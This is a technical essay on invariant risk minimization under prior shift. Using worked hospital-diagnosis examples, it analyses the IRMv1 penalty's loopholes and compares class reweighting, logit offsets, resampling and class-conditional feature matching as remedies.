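Checking the full constraint means refitting a classifier in every environment each time Φ changes, which is expensive. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty on how far the current classifier is from optimal. A penalty of this kind has a loophole, because making Φ tiny and the classifier w correspondingly large leaves the predictions alone while driving the penalty to zero. They closed it by fixing w, and showed that for linear predictors a single number, fixed at 1, is enough. The representation then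 produces the whole prediction. Writing f(x) for that output, read as log-odds, the objective is

minimize over f: Σₑ { Rᵉ(f) + λ · [d/dw Rᵉ(w·f) at w = 1]² }

The first term is the ordinary loss in environment e. The second asks whether multiplying all the log-odds by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower that loss, and λ sets how much this counts. For cross-entropy with a label of 0 or 1, the derivative works out as

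gₑ = average of f(X) · (p(X) − Y) in environment e,

where p(X) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(X))) is the predicted probability. I will call gₑ the *scale gradient*. It is positive if the predictions are too extreme and negative if they are too timid, in the sense that shrinking or stretching all the log-odds together would help.

Now take the predictor that outputs the log likelihood ratio, ln 3 = 1.10 for a positive test and −ln 7 = −1.95 for a negative one. These are the correct log-odds when the classes are balanced, so in hospital A every p(X) equals the true probability and the scale gradient is exactly zero. In hospital B it is not:

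| Result in hospital B | Share of patients | Log-odds | Predicted | True | Contribution to the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.36 | 1.10 | 75% | 25% | 0.198 |
| Negative | 0.64 | −1.95 | 12.5% | 1.6% | −0.136 |

The sum is about 0.062, and its square is 0.0038. With a penalty weight of 10,000, this adds 38 to the objective, while the two hospitals' losses total only 0.99. Predicting 50% for everyone has a total loss of 1.39 and no penalty, because zero log-odds stay zero whatever we multiply them by. The IRMv1 objective is therefore far lower for this useless predictor than for one with exactly the right likelihood ratios.

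The result depends heavily on the penalty weight. Grunenwald and colleagues chose a weight of 100, which was best or nearly best in 31 of the 48 settings they searched. At that weight the penalty here is 0.38. Above a weight of about 104, the useless predictor scores better than the likelihood-ratio predictor.

The two contributions in the table have opposite signs even though both predictions are too high. Shrinking the log-odds improves the 75% prediction by lowering it, but worsens the 12.5% prediction by raising it towards 50%. The scale that minimizes the loss in hospital B is about 0.84, which would change the predictions to 72% and 16%. The correct values are 25% and 1.6%. Hospital B needs a lower intercept, but the penalty only measures how the loss responds to changes in scale.

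Real data also contains sampling noise, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) warn in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM is very fragile to it. In a sample of 1,000 patients from hospital A, the measured scale gradient of the correct predictor will not be exactly zero, and at a penalty weight of 10,000 its square adds about 3 to the objective on average.

### What the scale gradient misses

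A different test is positive in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Its likelihood ratios are 4 and 1/4, so with balanced classes the predicted probability of disease is 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one. The test is right for 80% of the patients in each class, and therefore for 80% of all patients whatever the prevalence. The predictor always assigns 80% probability to the class it favors, which matches its accuracy in every hospital, so its scale gradient and the IRMv1 penalty are zero in all of them. The predictor still violates the full constraint, because a patient with a positive result in hospital B has only a 31% chance of disease.

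Under pure prior shift, the scale gradient of a fixed predictor is an average of two numbers, one for the sick and one for the healthy, weighted by the class proportions. For the likelihood-ratio predictor of the original test, these numbers are −0.077 and 0.077, so they cancel at a prevalence of 50% but not at 10%. If the penalty is zero in two hospitals with different prevalence, both numbers must be zero, so the penalty is zero at every prevalence.

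For the original test, exactly one predictor other than the useless one does this. It subtracts 0.38 from both log-odds, which gives 67% after a positive test and 9% after a negative one. These would be the correct probabilities in a hospital where 41% of patients had the disease. As λ grows, IRMv1 moves towards this predictor, and the same would happen with any two hospitals with different prevalences, since the 41% depends only on the test. The predictor preserves the likelihood ratios, so someone who knew about the 41% could correct the intercept afterwards, but without that correction the probabilities would be wrong in both hospitals.

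We can detect all of these violations by adding an intercept, a small constant b, to the log-odds. The loss changes with b at a rate equal to the average predicted probability minus the actual prevalence. This rate, the *intercept gradient*, is zero only if the predicted probabilities sum to the actual number of sick patients.

| Predictor (after a positive, after a negative) | Scale gradient in A | Scale gradient in B | Intercept gradient in A | Intercept gradient in B |
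| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test, correct for 50% prevalence (75%, 12.5%) | 0 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Original test, correct for 41% prevalence (67%, 9%) | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Test with equal error rates (80%, 20%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Same prediction for everyone (50%, 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Adding the intercept to the penalty would bring IRMv1 closer to the full constraint, which causes the problem under prior shift. The two equations from the fairness proof set the intercept gradient to zero in both hospitals, and only perfect prediction solves them. The intercept gradient is useful for checking a finished model, but penalizing it would rule out every predictor that ever outputs a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

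Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor that satisfies the full constraint has a zero scale gradient, but that the reverse is false. Requiring only a zero scale gradient can therefore give worse results than ordinary training, even when the class proportions are equal. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, X₁ for the shape and X₂ for the colour, and varied how often each agreed with the label. When X₁ agreed 75% of the time and X₂ agreed 90% and 80% of the time in two training environments, requiring a zero scale gradient produced a predictor that used X₁ alone, as intended. When X₁ agreed 90% of the time and X₂ 80% and 75%, it produced a predictor that still used the colour. In an environment where X₂ agreed only 10% of the time, the predictor that still used the colour had a squared-error loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the predictor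 that used X₁ alone.

### Features that identify the hospital

The proof above also implies that if a representation leaves the label uncertain and satisfies IRM's constraint while class proportions differ, its distribution within the classes must change between hospitals. This is not a problem when the representation captures a cause of the disease, such as chemical exposure. In a purely anticausal problem, however, the features include no such causes, so any such representation depends on something other than stable evidence of the disease.

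The easiest way for Φ to satisfy the constraint is to identify the hospital. The constraint compares P(Y|Φ) only at values of Φ that occur in more than one environment. Suppose each scan carries a stamp with the hospital's name and Φ keeps only the stamp. The two hospitals then share no values of Φ, and a classifier that predicts 50% for stamp A and 10% for stamp B is optimal in both. The stamp therefore satisfies the constraint, which the test result violates, even though the stamp contains no medical information about the individual patient.

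Once the representation includes the stamp, it can also include any shortcut without penalty. Hospital A used the portable scanner for 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones, while hospital B used it for half of each group. Given the stamp and the scanner, the best predicted probability of sickness in hospital A is 80% for patients scanned with the portable scanner and 20% for the rest. In hospital B it is 10% for everyone. One classifier can make all of these predictions, so the IRM penalty is zero. The summed training loss is 0.83, lower than the 0.92 of the zero-penalty predictor that uses only the medical test. A model that used the stamp, scanner and test together would have an even lower loss, also with zero penalty. The constraint no longer separates stable features from unstable ones, and training amounts to ERM with the hospital as an extra input.

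IRMv1 has the same loophole, since a predictor that is calibrated within each hospital has a scale gradient of zero there. Such a predictor may work well in hospitals A and B but fail at hospital C, whose stamp it has never seen. The constraint doesn't determine how the classifier responds to the new stamp, so a model that has learned how hospital A uses its scanner may apply that pattern to patients for whom it is uninformative.

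Neural networks can often recognize an institution from its notes or scans without a literal stamp. Kamath and colleagues describe an earlier construction by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski in which the environments barely overlap and a representation can memorize them. The resulting predictor nearly matches IRM on the training environments but does no better than ERM far from them.

### An experiment with two bits

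Wang and Veitch tested IRMv1 under prior shift in 2022 with a version of the two-bit problem. The label is +1 or −1 and causes both bits. X₁ always agrees with it 75% of the time. X₂ is a shortcut, and both its agreement with the label and the class proportions vary:

| Environment | Share of positive labels | X₁ agrees with label | X₂ agrees with label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 1 | 10% | 75% | 90% |
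| Training 2 | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Training 3 | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Training 4 | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Test | 50% | 75% | 10% |

They chose 75% for X₁ partly to avoid the values at which Kamath and colleagues had seen IRMv1 fail with balanced classes. A model that ignores X₂ and follows X₁ gets 75% of the test examples right.

The third column below lists the outputs that Wang and Veitch report for IRMv1 trained with cross-entropy. The remaining columns follow from those outputs and the test environment's parameters.

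| X₁ | X₂ | IRMv1 output (log-odds) | Predicted label | Share of test examples | Share with this input and predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 2.53 | +1 | 15% | 3.75% |
| +1 | −1 | −0.93 | −1 | 35% | 1.25% |
| −1 | +1 | −0.08 | −1 | 35% | 33.75% |
| −1 | −1 | −3.19 | −1 | 15% | 3.75% |

The last column adds up to a test accuracy of 42.5%, worse than tossing a coin. If the −0.08 in the third row had been slightly above zero, the predictions would have followed X₂ and accuracy would have been 10%. In either case the model relies heavily on the shortcut, since with X₁ at +1, switching X₂ changes the predicted probability of a positive label from 93% to 28%.

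Wang and Veitch attribute the failure to prior shift, which makes IRM enforce the wrong kind of invariance. This is correct for the full constraint, which forbids using X₁ alone because P(Y|X₁) changes with the class proportions, but it does not fully explain the IRMv1 result. X₁ is wrong 25% of the time in both classes, so the predictor that outputs ln 3 when X₁ is +1 and −ln 3 when it is −1 has a scale gradient of zero in all four training environments, and IRMv1 does not penalize it. The published outputs have nonzero scale gradients of about −0.08, 0.13, −0.01 and −0.08.

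Summed over the four environments, the training loss is about 1.35 for the published predictor, which uses the shortcut, and 2.25 for the one that uses only X₁. The squared gradients add up to 0.030, so the 0.90 difference in loss exceeds the penalty as long as λ is below about 30. Wang and Veitch do not give the value of λ they used.

A much larger penalty weight should have produced the right answer here. For a fixed predictor, the scale gradient depends on the class proportions, on how often X₂ agrees with the label, and on the product of the two. Four environments this varied force all of those terms to zero, and the X₁ predictor has the lowest loss among the solutions to the resulting equations. This result depends on X₁ having equal error rates. If the hospital test replaced X₁, even an unlimited weight would give the probabilities for a prevalence of 41%. Wang and Veitch's remedy,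 which gives all the environments the same class proportions before applying the penalty, recovered a predictor that reaches 75%.

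## Give all environments the same class proportions before applying the penalty

Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM can work in an anticausal problem when every environment has the same class proportions, because a stable P(X|Y) then makes P(Y|X) stable too. Hospitals rarely have equal prevalence, but we can weight their patients to equalize it. Wang and Veitch proposed this version of IRM as g-IRM, though *reweighted IRM* is a more descriptive name.

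### Weighting the patients

1. Choose reference proportions P₀(Y), such as 50% sick and 50% healthy.
2. In each environment e, give every example with label y the weight P₀(y)/Pₑ(y).
3. Apply the IRM constraint to the weighted losses.

Hospital A already has 50% sick patients, so its weights are all 1. In hospital B, each sick patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each healthy patient a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. For 1,000 patients this gives:

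| Result in hospital B | Sick | Healthy | Probability of disease | Sick, weighted | Healthy, weighted | Probability of disease, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 90 | 270 | 25% | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| Negative | 10 | 630 | 1.6% | 50 | 350 | 12.5% |

Hospital B's weighted counts are the same as hospital A's, so one classifier is optimal in both. The likelihood-ratio predictor's scale gradient in hospital B changes from 0.062 to zero, and IRMv1 no longer penalizes the predictor.

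Its intercept gradient is also zero in both hospitals, so the penalty can include an intercept. Without weights, adding the intercept would have excluded every useful predictor. The stricter penalty excludes the predictor whose probabilities were right only for a prevalence of 41%.

The portable scanner still violates the constraint, because after weighting, 80% of the patients scanned with it in hospital A are sick, compared with 50% in hospital B. The hospital's stamp by itself no longer helps to predict the disease, since half the weighted patients are sick under either stamp. But a representation that contains both the stamp and the scanner satisfies the constraint even after weighting, because none of its values occur in both hospitals.

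### Why it works for any reference proportions

In anticausal problems that meet the assumptions of Wang and Veitch's Theorem 10, a representation whose distribution within each class is the same in all environments satisfies the reweighted IRM constraint for any choice of P₀ (Theorem 13). The counterpart for confounded-descendant problems needs no weights, because a representation with a stable P(Y|Φ) satisfies the ordinary IRM constraint.

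To prove the anticausal part, split the weighted loss in environment e by class:

weighted loss = Σ_y Pₑ(y) · [P₀(y)/Pₑ(y)] · (average loss in class y) = Σ_y P₀(y) · (average loss in class y)

The weights cancel each environment's own class proportions. For a given classifier, the average loss in a class depends only on the distribution of Φ(X) within that class, which we assume is the same in every environment. The weighted loss is therefore the same function of the classifier in every environment and has the same minimum. The proof works for any loss function and any type of classifier.

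The converse is false. A representation that keeps the extra brightness from hospital B's camera satisfies the reweighted constraint because the brightness doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, even though the representation's distribution within each class differs between the hospitals. Reweighted IRM is thus a weaker requirement than class-conditional matching. It allows harmless differences like this one, but it also allows the combination of stamp and scanner.

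### Weight the loss as well as the penalty

One could weight only the IRMv1 penalty and leave the prediction loss unweighted. Wang and Veitch found that this made no difference in their two-bit experiments. However, the class proportions in those experiments average 50% across the four training environments, so weighting the prediction loss changes little.

In the two hospitals, the average prevalence is 30%. With a very large penalty weight, weighting only the penalty gives probabilities of about 58% after a positive test and 9% after a negative one, because the unweighted loss favours the probabilities for a prevalence of 30% while the penalty is computed at 50%. The log-odds for a positive and a negative test then differ by 2.66 instead of 3.04, which changing the intercept cannot correct. Weighting both the loss and the penalty gives the correct probabilities of 75% and 12.5%.

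In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mismatch, in which the weights apply to the prediction loss but not to the penalty. Their method learns weights that emphasize difficult examples within each environment. On synthetic data, using the same weights in both terms raised accuracy in the worst group by 3.2 to 7.9 percentage points over weighting the prediction loss alone. This is only indirect evidence about class weights, and the mismatched version also concentrated its weights on very few examples, which may account for part of the difference.

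### Resampling

Instead of weighting patients, we can change how often they appear in training. *Downsampling* hospital B would keep all 100 sick patients and a random 100 of the 900 healthy ones. *Upsampling* would draw each sick patient about nine times as often as each healthy one. In expectation, both methods have the same effect on the loss as weighting, apart from the overall size of the data set.

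Resampling has a practical advantage over weighting when training in small batches. A random batch of 20 patients from hospital B has a 12% chance of containing no sick patients, and then no set of weights can balance it. Resampling can put ten patients of each class in every batch. Upsampling should be done after splitting off the test data, so that copies of one patient do not end up in both the training and test sets.

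Tan and colleagues compared both forms of resampling with IRM and other methods on two collections of clinical notes and one of hate speech. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data had the opposite ratio. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Substance abuse in notes | Mortality from notes | Hate speech | Average |
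| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Removing the association between source and label helped more than the IRM penalty did. The two forms of resampling differed by no more than the variation between runs. No method in the comparison applied the IRM penalty to resampled data, so it remains open whether the penalty adds anything once the classes are balanced.

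### Adding a fixed offset for each environment

The third approach leaves the data alone and changes the model's output during training. Let f(x) be the output, read as log-odds, and let bₑ be the log prior odds in environment e. For training examples from e, the predicted log-odds are

f(x) + bₑ

By Bayes' rule, the correct log-odds in environment e are the log likelihood ratio plus the offset bₑ. If P(X|Y) is stable, the true log likelihood ratio is therefore an optimal choice of f(x) in every environment. The offset is 0 in hospital A and −2.20 in hospital B. After a positive test, f = 1.10 gives log-odds of 1.10 in A and −1.10 in B, which correspond to the correct probabilities of 75% and 25%.

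To use the offset with IRMv1, we multiply f by the scale factor and then add bₑ. The gradient with respect to the scale factor is then the average of f(X) · (pₑ(X) − Y), where pₑ is the probability after adding the offset. If f is the true log likelihood ratio, pₑ is the correct probability in both hospitals, so both gradients are zero. With more than two classes, we add log Pₑ(y) to the score of each class y.

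Researchers developed this technique, *logit adjustment*, mainly for single data sets with rare classes. *BeeTLe* (2023), a model that predicts which parts of a protein antibodies will bind to, uses the two-class form. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows that training with the offset on one data set is equivalent to ordinary training followed by a change in the model's intercepts. With several environments, the offsets differ, so no single intercept can replace them.

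Separate offsets have a precedent in federated learning, where institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) adjusts each participant's outputs using the logarithms of its class proportions. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) instead learns a shift and a scale for each participant. A learned scale would defeat IRMv1, because training could adjust each hospital's scale until its scale gradient was zero, even if the predictor relied on the scanner. Offsets calculated from class counts avoid this problem because they are not trained.

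### Choosing between weights and offsets

Weights are safer than offsets when the model is too simple to represent the true log likelihood ratio. The proof of Theorem 13 holds for any type of classifier, because the weighted loss is the same function in every hospital. With offsets, the loss still differs between hospitals, and only the true log likelihood ratio is certain to be optimal in all of them. If the model can't represent it, the best approximation may differ between hospitals.

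Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove a related result for a single data set. Even if the model's scores have a limited range, minimizing their class-weighted losses also minimizes the balanced error, which counts every class equally. With offsets, this is guaranteed only if the scores can take any value and the offsets use the full log prior, but some practitioners multiply the log prior by a tuned constant.

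Offsets have an advantage over weights in flexible networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training but lose their effect as the network learns to separate the training classes. Once every training example has almost no loss, multiplying some of those losses by 5 makes little difference. L2 regularization and batch normalization restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. With an offset, f must be 2.20 higher for a sick patient in hospital B than for one in hospital A to reach the same loss.

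Neither method prevents overfitting from making the IRMv1 penalty uninformative. If the network assigns nearly 100% probability to every correct training label, f(X) · (p(X) − Y) is close to zero for each patient, and so is the penalty, even if the network relies on a shortcut. It therefore helps to calculate the penalty on held-out patients from each training hospital as well.

### What reweighting costs

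Unequal weights make estimates noisier. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 patients from hospital B, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.56²) ≈ 360. This means that 100 sick and 900 healthy patients let us compare the two classes about as precisely as 180 of each would. If only one of the 1,000 patients were sick, that patient would have a weight of 500 and the effective sample size would be about 4.

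The noise also increases the penalty. At a penalty weight of 10,000, it adds about 9 to the correct predictor's objective for 1,000 reweighted patients from hospital B, compared with about 3 for hospital A.

Offsets lose less information than weights. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, only 10 sick patients in hospital B test negative, and weighting counts each of them five times. The standard error of the estimated log-odds after a negative test is about 0.17 with weights and 0.12 with offsets. After a positive test, it is about 0.05 with either method.

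Reweighting fails when a class is absent from an environment, because the weight for that class would be P₀(y)/0. If a clinic has only healthy patients, there are also no sick patients to upsample. The offset would be minus infinity, so the model would predict "healthy" for everyone at that clinic regardless of f, and the clinic would contribute nothing to training. One can leave the clinic out or, with more than two classes, restrict the comparison to the classes that all environments share.

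The reference proportions determine which errors matter most. Reweighting hospital B to 50% sick multiplies the weight of an error on a sick patient by nine relative to an error on a healthy one. This changes only the intercept of an unrestricted model, but it can also change which features a restricted model keeps. Suppose a model may use only one of two tests, either the original or one that is positive in 60% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Both tests satisfy the reweighted constraint at any P₀.

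| Reference prevalence | Loss with the original test | Loss with the other test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.488 | 0.498 |
| 10% | 0.254 | 0.235 |

The original test is better when 50% of patients have the disease, but the other is better at 10% because it raises fewer false alarms. A sensible value for P₀ is therefore the rate of disease where the model will be used, if we know it roughly. If P₀ differs from that rate, the final probabilities need a separate correction. A P₀ of 10% would also keep hospital B's effective sample size at 1,000 patients and reduce hospital A's to about 610.

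### The two-bit experiment after reweighting

Wang and Veitch applied reweighted IRM to the two-bit problem in which the label causes both the stable bit X₁ and the shortcut X₂. These are the outputs in log-odds:

| X₁ | X₂ | Reweighted IRMv1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 1.16 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.08 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.11 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.03 |

The reweighted predictor barely depends on the shortcut, X₂. When X₁ is +1, switching X₂ lowers the predicted probability of a positive label from 76% to 75%, compared with a drop from 93% to 28% without weights. All four outputs are close to ±ln 3 ≈ ±1.10, the correct log-odds for X₁ alone when the classes are balanced.

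They then reversed one causal arrow, so that X₁ causes the label and the label causes X₂. The label still agrees with X₁ 75% of the time, but the share of examples with X₁ = +1 now differs between environments, which makes the class proportions differ. Ordinary IRMv1 succeeded, giving outputs of 1.1 or −1.1 that depended only on X₁. Reweighted IRMv1 returned zero for every input, a predicted probability of 50%.

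To see why, take 1,000 examples from the first environment. X₁ is +1 in 100 of them, of which 75 have a positive label and 25 a negative one. Of the 900 with X₁ = −1, 225 have a positive label and 675 a negative one. That makes 300 positive and 700 negative labels, so balancing the classes requires weights of 5/3 and 5/7. Among the examples with X₁ = +1, the weighted counts are then 125 positive and 18 negative, and the probability of a positive label rises from 75% to 87.5%. The other environments have different class proportions and therefore different weights:

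| Environment | Share with X₁ = +1 | Share of positive labels | P(Y=+1 given X₁=+1), before | P(Y=+1 given X₁=+1), after | Label agrees with X₁, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 75% | 87.5% | 61% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 75% | 56% | 61% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 75% | 82% | 72% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 75% | 67% | 72% |

After reweighting, the previously stable relation between X₁ and the label differs between environments. A predictor that outputs +c or −c according to X₁, with c nonzero, has a zero scale gradient only if its confidence equals the share of cases in which X₁ and the label agree. That share is now 61% in two environments and 72% in the other two, so no nonzero c avoids the penalty in all four. Using the shortcut X₂ doesn't avoid it either, because X₂ still agrees with the label between 80% and 95% of the time, depending on the environment. The remaining way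 to avoid the penalty is to set c = 0, which means predicting 50% for everyone.

The same would happen with the chemical exposure from earlier. In both hospitals, 55% of exposed patients have the disease. Weighting hospital B to a prevalence of 50% would raise its figure to 92% and leave hospital A's at 55%.

Weighting by the label, like selecting patients by their label, preserves P(X|Y) but generally changes P(Y|X). Weights based only on the features preserve P(Y|X) and generally change P(X|Y). *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) uses such weights to create artificial environments with different feature distributions.

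### Rebalancing that papers do not report

Wang and Veitch remark that people who use IRM routinely standardize the class proportions, often without documenting it. They regard this as a change in the assumed causal structure rather than a harmless aid to optimization. They don't count how often this happens, but Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) make a consistent observation in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, noting that most methods for generalizing to new environments implicitly assume balanced labels across the training environments.

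Published results are hard to interpret when balancing isn't reported. If a paper reports that IRM worked on data from several hospitals, the method may have been reweighted IRM, and someone who repeats the experiment on the raw data could get a different result. If the environments already have the same class proportions, as in the original coloured digits, all the weights are 1 and the two methods are identical.

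The class weights have to come from each environment's own class counts. Many programs instead calculate one weight per class from the pooled data. Pooling 1,000 patients from each hospital gives 600 sick and 1,400 healthy, and balancing these totals changes the weighted prevalence to 70% in hospital A and 21% in hospital B. This multiplies both hospitals' prior odds by the same factor, so their log-odds still differ by 2.20 and the IRM constraint still has no solution.

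## Match the feature distribution within each class

Reweighted IRM accepts a representation that contains both the hospital's stamp and the scanner, because no value of that representation occurs in both hospitals. Class-conditional matching excludes it, because the stamp differs between the hospitals even among patients of the same class. Many methods match the distribution of Φ(X) between hospitals without separating patients by class. This is easier because it needs no labels, but under prior shift it can remove the medical evidence and keep a shortcut.

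### Why matching the overall distribution fails

If a share π of patients are sick, the share who test positive is 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.6π. This gives 60% in hospital A and 36% in hospital B. The two rates could be equal only if the prevalences were equal or the test were useless. The choice of scanner behaves in the opposite way:

| Feature | All patients, A and B | Sick patients, A and B | Healthy patients, A and B |
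| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive test | 60% and 36% | 90% and 90% | 30% and 30% |
| Portable scanner | 50% and 50% | 80% and 50% | 20% and 50% |

A method that matches the overall feature distribution would discard the test result and keep the scanner type. Diagnosing everyone scanned with the portable machine as sick is wrong for 20% of patients in hospital A and 50% in hospital B.

A flexible network might instead keep the test result but distort it. To raise hospital B's positive rate to 60%, it would have to turn 24 of the 64 negative results per 100 patients into positives. If it picked them at random, 56% of B's healthy patients would look positive instead of 30%. Diagnosing patients by the distorted result would then be wrong for 51% of them, compared with 28% for the original result.

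Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound on the error. For two environments A and B and any classifier built on Φ,

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ · [d(P_A(Y), P_B(Y)) − d(P_A(Φ), P_B(Φ))]²

Here ε is the error rate and d is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, the square root of the mean KL divergence, in bits, of the two distributions from their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the class proportions are at least as far apart as the distributions of Φ.

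By the triangle inequality, the distance between the class proportions in A and B is at most the sum of three distances between label distributions, which are true to predicted in A, predicted in A to predicted in B, and predicted to true in B. The second is at most the distance between the distributions of Φ, since the classifier computes its predictions from Φ. The first and third are each at most the square root of the error rate in that environment. So √ε_A + √ε_B is at least the difference in the square brackets, and squaring gives the bound.

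The distance between the two hospitals' class proportions is 0.38. If Φ has the same overall distribution in both, the error rates must add up to at least 0.38²/2, or about 7%. Counting diagnoses gives a much higher bound. Because the distributions match, a classifier that uses Φ diagnoses the same share q of patients as sick in both hospitals. Its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| in A and |0.1 − q| in B, so the two rates add up to at least 40%.

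Zhao and colleagues assumed that there are two classes and that the features determine the label exactly. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the bound to noisy labels and any number of classes. They showed that the bound also applies to a popular variant that matches Φ combined with the model's class predictions, so matching within predicted classes is no substitute for matching within the true ones.

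Equal class proportions remove this bound, but matching the overall feature distributions can still fail. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which half of each environment belongs to each class, and a transformation maps one environment's positive examples exactly onto the other's negative ones. The overall distributions match perfectly, yet any classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to 100%.

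In experiments on three collections of digits with different class proportions, a network was trained to match the overall feature distributions. Its accuracy on the new collection rose for about the first ten iterations, then slowly declined even as training accuracy kept improving.

*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) uses two small regression problems in which the label causes the features to show that matching the features' overall means can fail when the label distribution (in classification, the class proportions) also shifts. In the first problem, only the features shifted between environments, and matching reduced the squared error in the new environment from 2.60 to 0.09. In the second, the label shifted too, and matching raised the error from 0.20 to 4.07. The shifts in the label and in one feature cancelled, so that feature had the same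 distribution in both environments. The method relied on that feature alone and predicted a label near 1 where the true average was −1.

### What matching within classes guarantees

Class-conditional matching requires

P_e(Φ(X) | Y=y) to be the same in every environment e, for each class y.

Equivalently, Φ(X) is independent of the environment given Y. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this *generalized label shift*, because it requires the class-conditional distribution to be stable in the representation rather than in the raw input. For example, images of digits from two collections may look different while the digits' outlines look similar. Unlike matching the overall feature distribution, this condition allows a perfect classifier when class proportions differ. A constant representation also satisfies it, so training must combine the matching penalty with a prediction loss.

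A fixed classifier has the same error rate within each class in every environment where the condition holds, including new ones. Someone who diagnoses every positive result as disease misses 10% of the sick and raises a false alarm for 30% of the healthy. At prevalence π, the total error is 0.1π + 0.3(1 − π), which is 20% in hospital A, 28% in hospital B, and at most 30% whatever the prevalence.

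Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove two bounds for the general case. With perfect matching, the error rates in two environments add up to at most twice the worst-class error, which is 2 × 30% = 60% here against an actual 48%. The second bound also covers imperfect matching among k classes:

|ε_A − ε_B| ≤ (total difference in class proportions) × (worst-class error in A) + 2(k − 1)Δ

The total difference is the sum of the gaps for all classes, which is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for the hospitals. Δ is the largest difference between environments in how often the classifier mistakes one given class for another. With perfect matching, Δ is zero and the upper bound on the gap is 24 percentage points, three times the actual gap of 8. A developer with labelled patients from both hospitals can measure Δ directly.

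These results are about whether the error is stable, and a stable error can still be large. In hospital B, the stable rule misdiagnoses 28% of patients, while diagnosing everyone as healthy would misdiagnose only 10%.

### Matching the class means

The simplest method calculates the mean of Φ(X) for each class in each environment and penalizes the squared differences between environments within each class. Chen and Bühlmann use a strict version for linear models, the *conditional invariance penalty*, which minimizes the average prediction error while requiring the model's mean output, given the label, to be equal in all training environments.

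For example, a linear score could add β₁ for a positive test and β₂ for a portable scan. Its mean differs between hospitals A and B by 0.3β₂ among the sick and by −0.3β₂ among the healthy. Matching the score within each class therefore forces β₂ to zero and leaves β₁ free. The overall means differ by 0.24β₁, so matching them would force β₁ to zero and leave β₂ free.

A strict constraint rules out useful features even when they differ only slightly between environments. Suppose hospital B sees milder cases, and only 80% of its sick patients test positive. The score must then ignore the test as well as the scanner. A penalty can allow small differences. The squared differences in class means add up to 0.01 for the test and 0.18 for the scanner, so a moderate penalty can suppress the scanner's effect on the score and keep much of the test's.

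The method needs labels from at least two environments. Chen and Bühlmann contrast it with two related methods. Gong and colleagues (2016) proposed using one labelled environment and unlabelled data from the place of use to find features with stable class-conditional distributions, but this requires assumptions that are hard to check. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used a single data set containing several images of the same person or object, and penalized variation in the output among images with the same identity and label. Hospitals could apply this penalty to patients scanned on two machines.

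Distributions with equal means can still differ. If half the sick patients in hospital A have a score of −1 and half have +1, while all those in hospital B have 0, the mean is 0 in both hospitals, but a sick patient's hospital can be determined exactly from the score.

### Huh and Baidya's rule for the mean output

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reached nearly the same condition as the conditional invariance penalty by a different route. IRM examines how the loss responds to small changes in the model's output. They examined how it responds to small changes in the label, and required this response to be equal in all environments. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the label is minus the output, so the requirement becomes

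E_e[f(X) | Y=y] is the same in every environment e, for each class y.

Huh and Baidya call the method MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM". The practical version codes the labels as +1 and −1 and equalizes the average of f(X) · Y across environments. This constraint is linear in the output, whereas the IRMv1 constraint also involves the predicted probability. For a linear model and a convex loss, every local optimum is therefore also a global optimum. They prove that the constraint removes every shortcut from a linear model if there are more training environments than shortcut dimensions and the shortcuts vary independently enough. With fewer environments, two shortcuts can offset each other.

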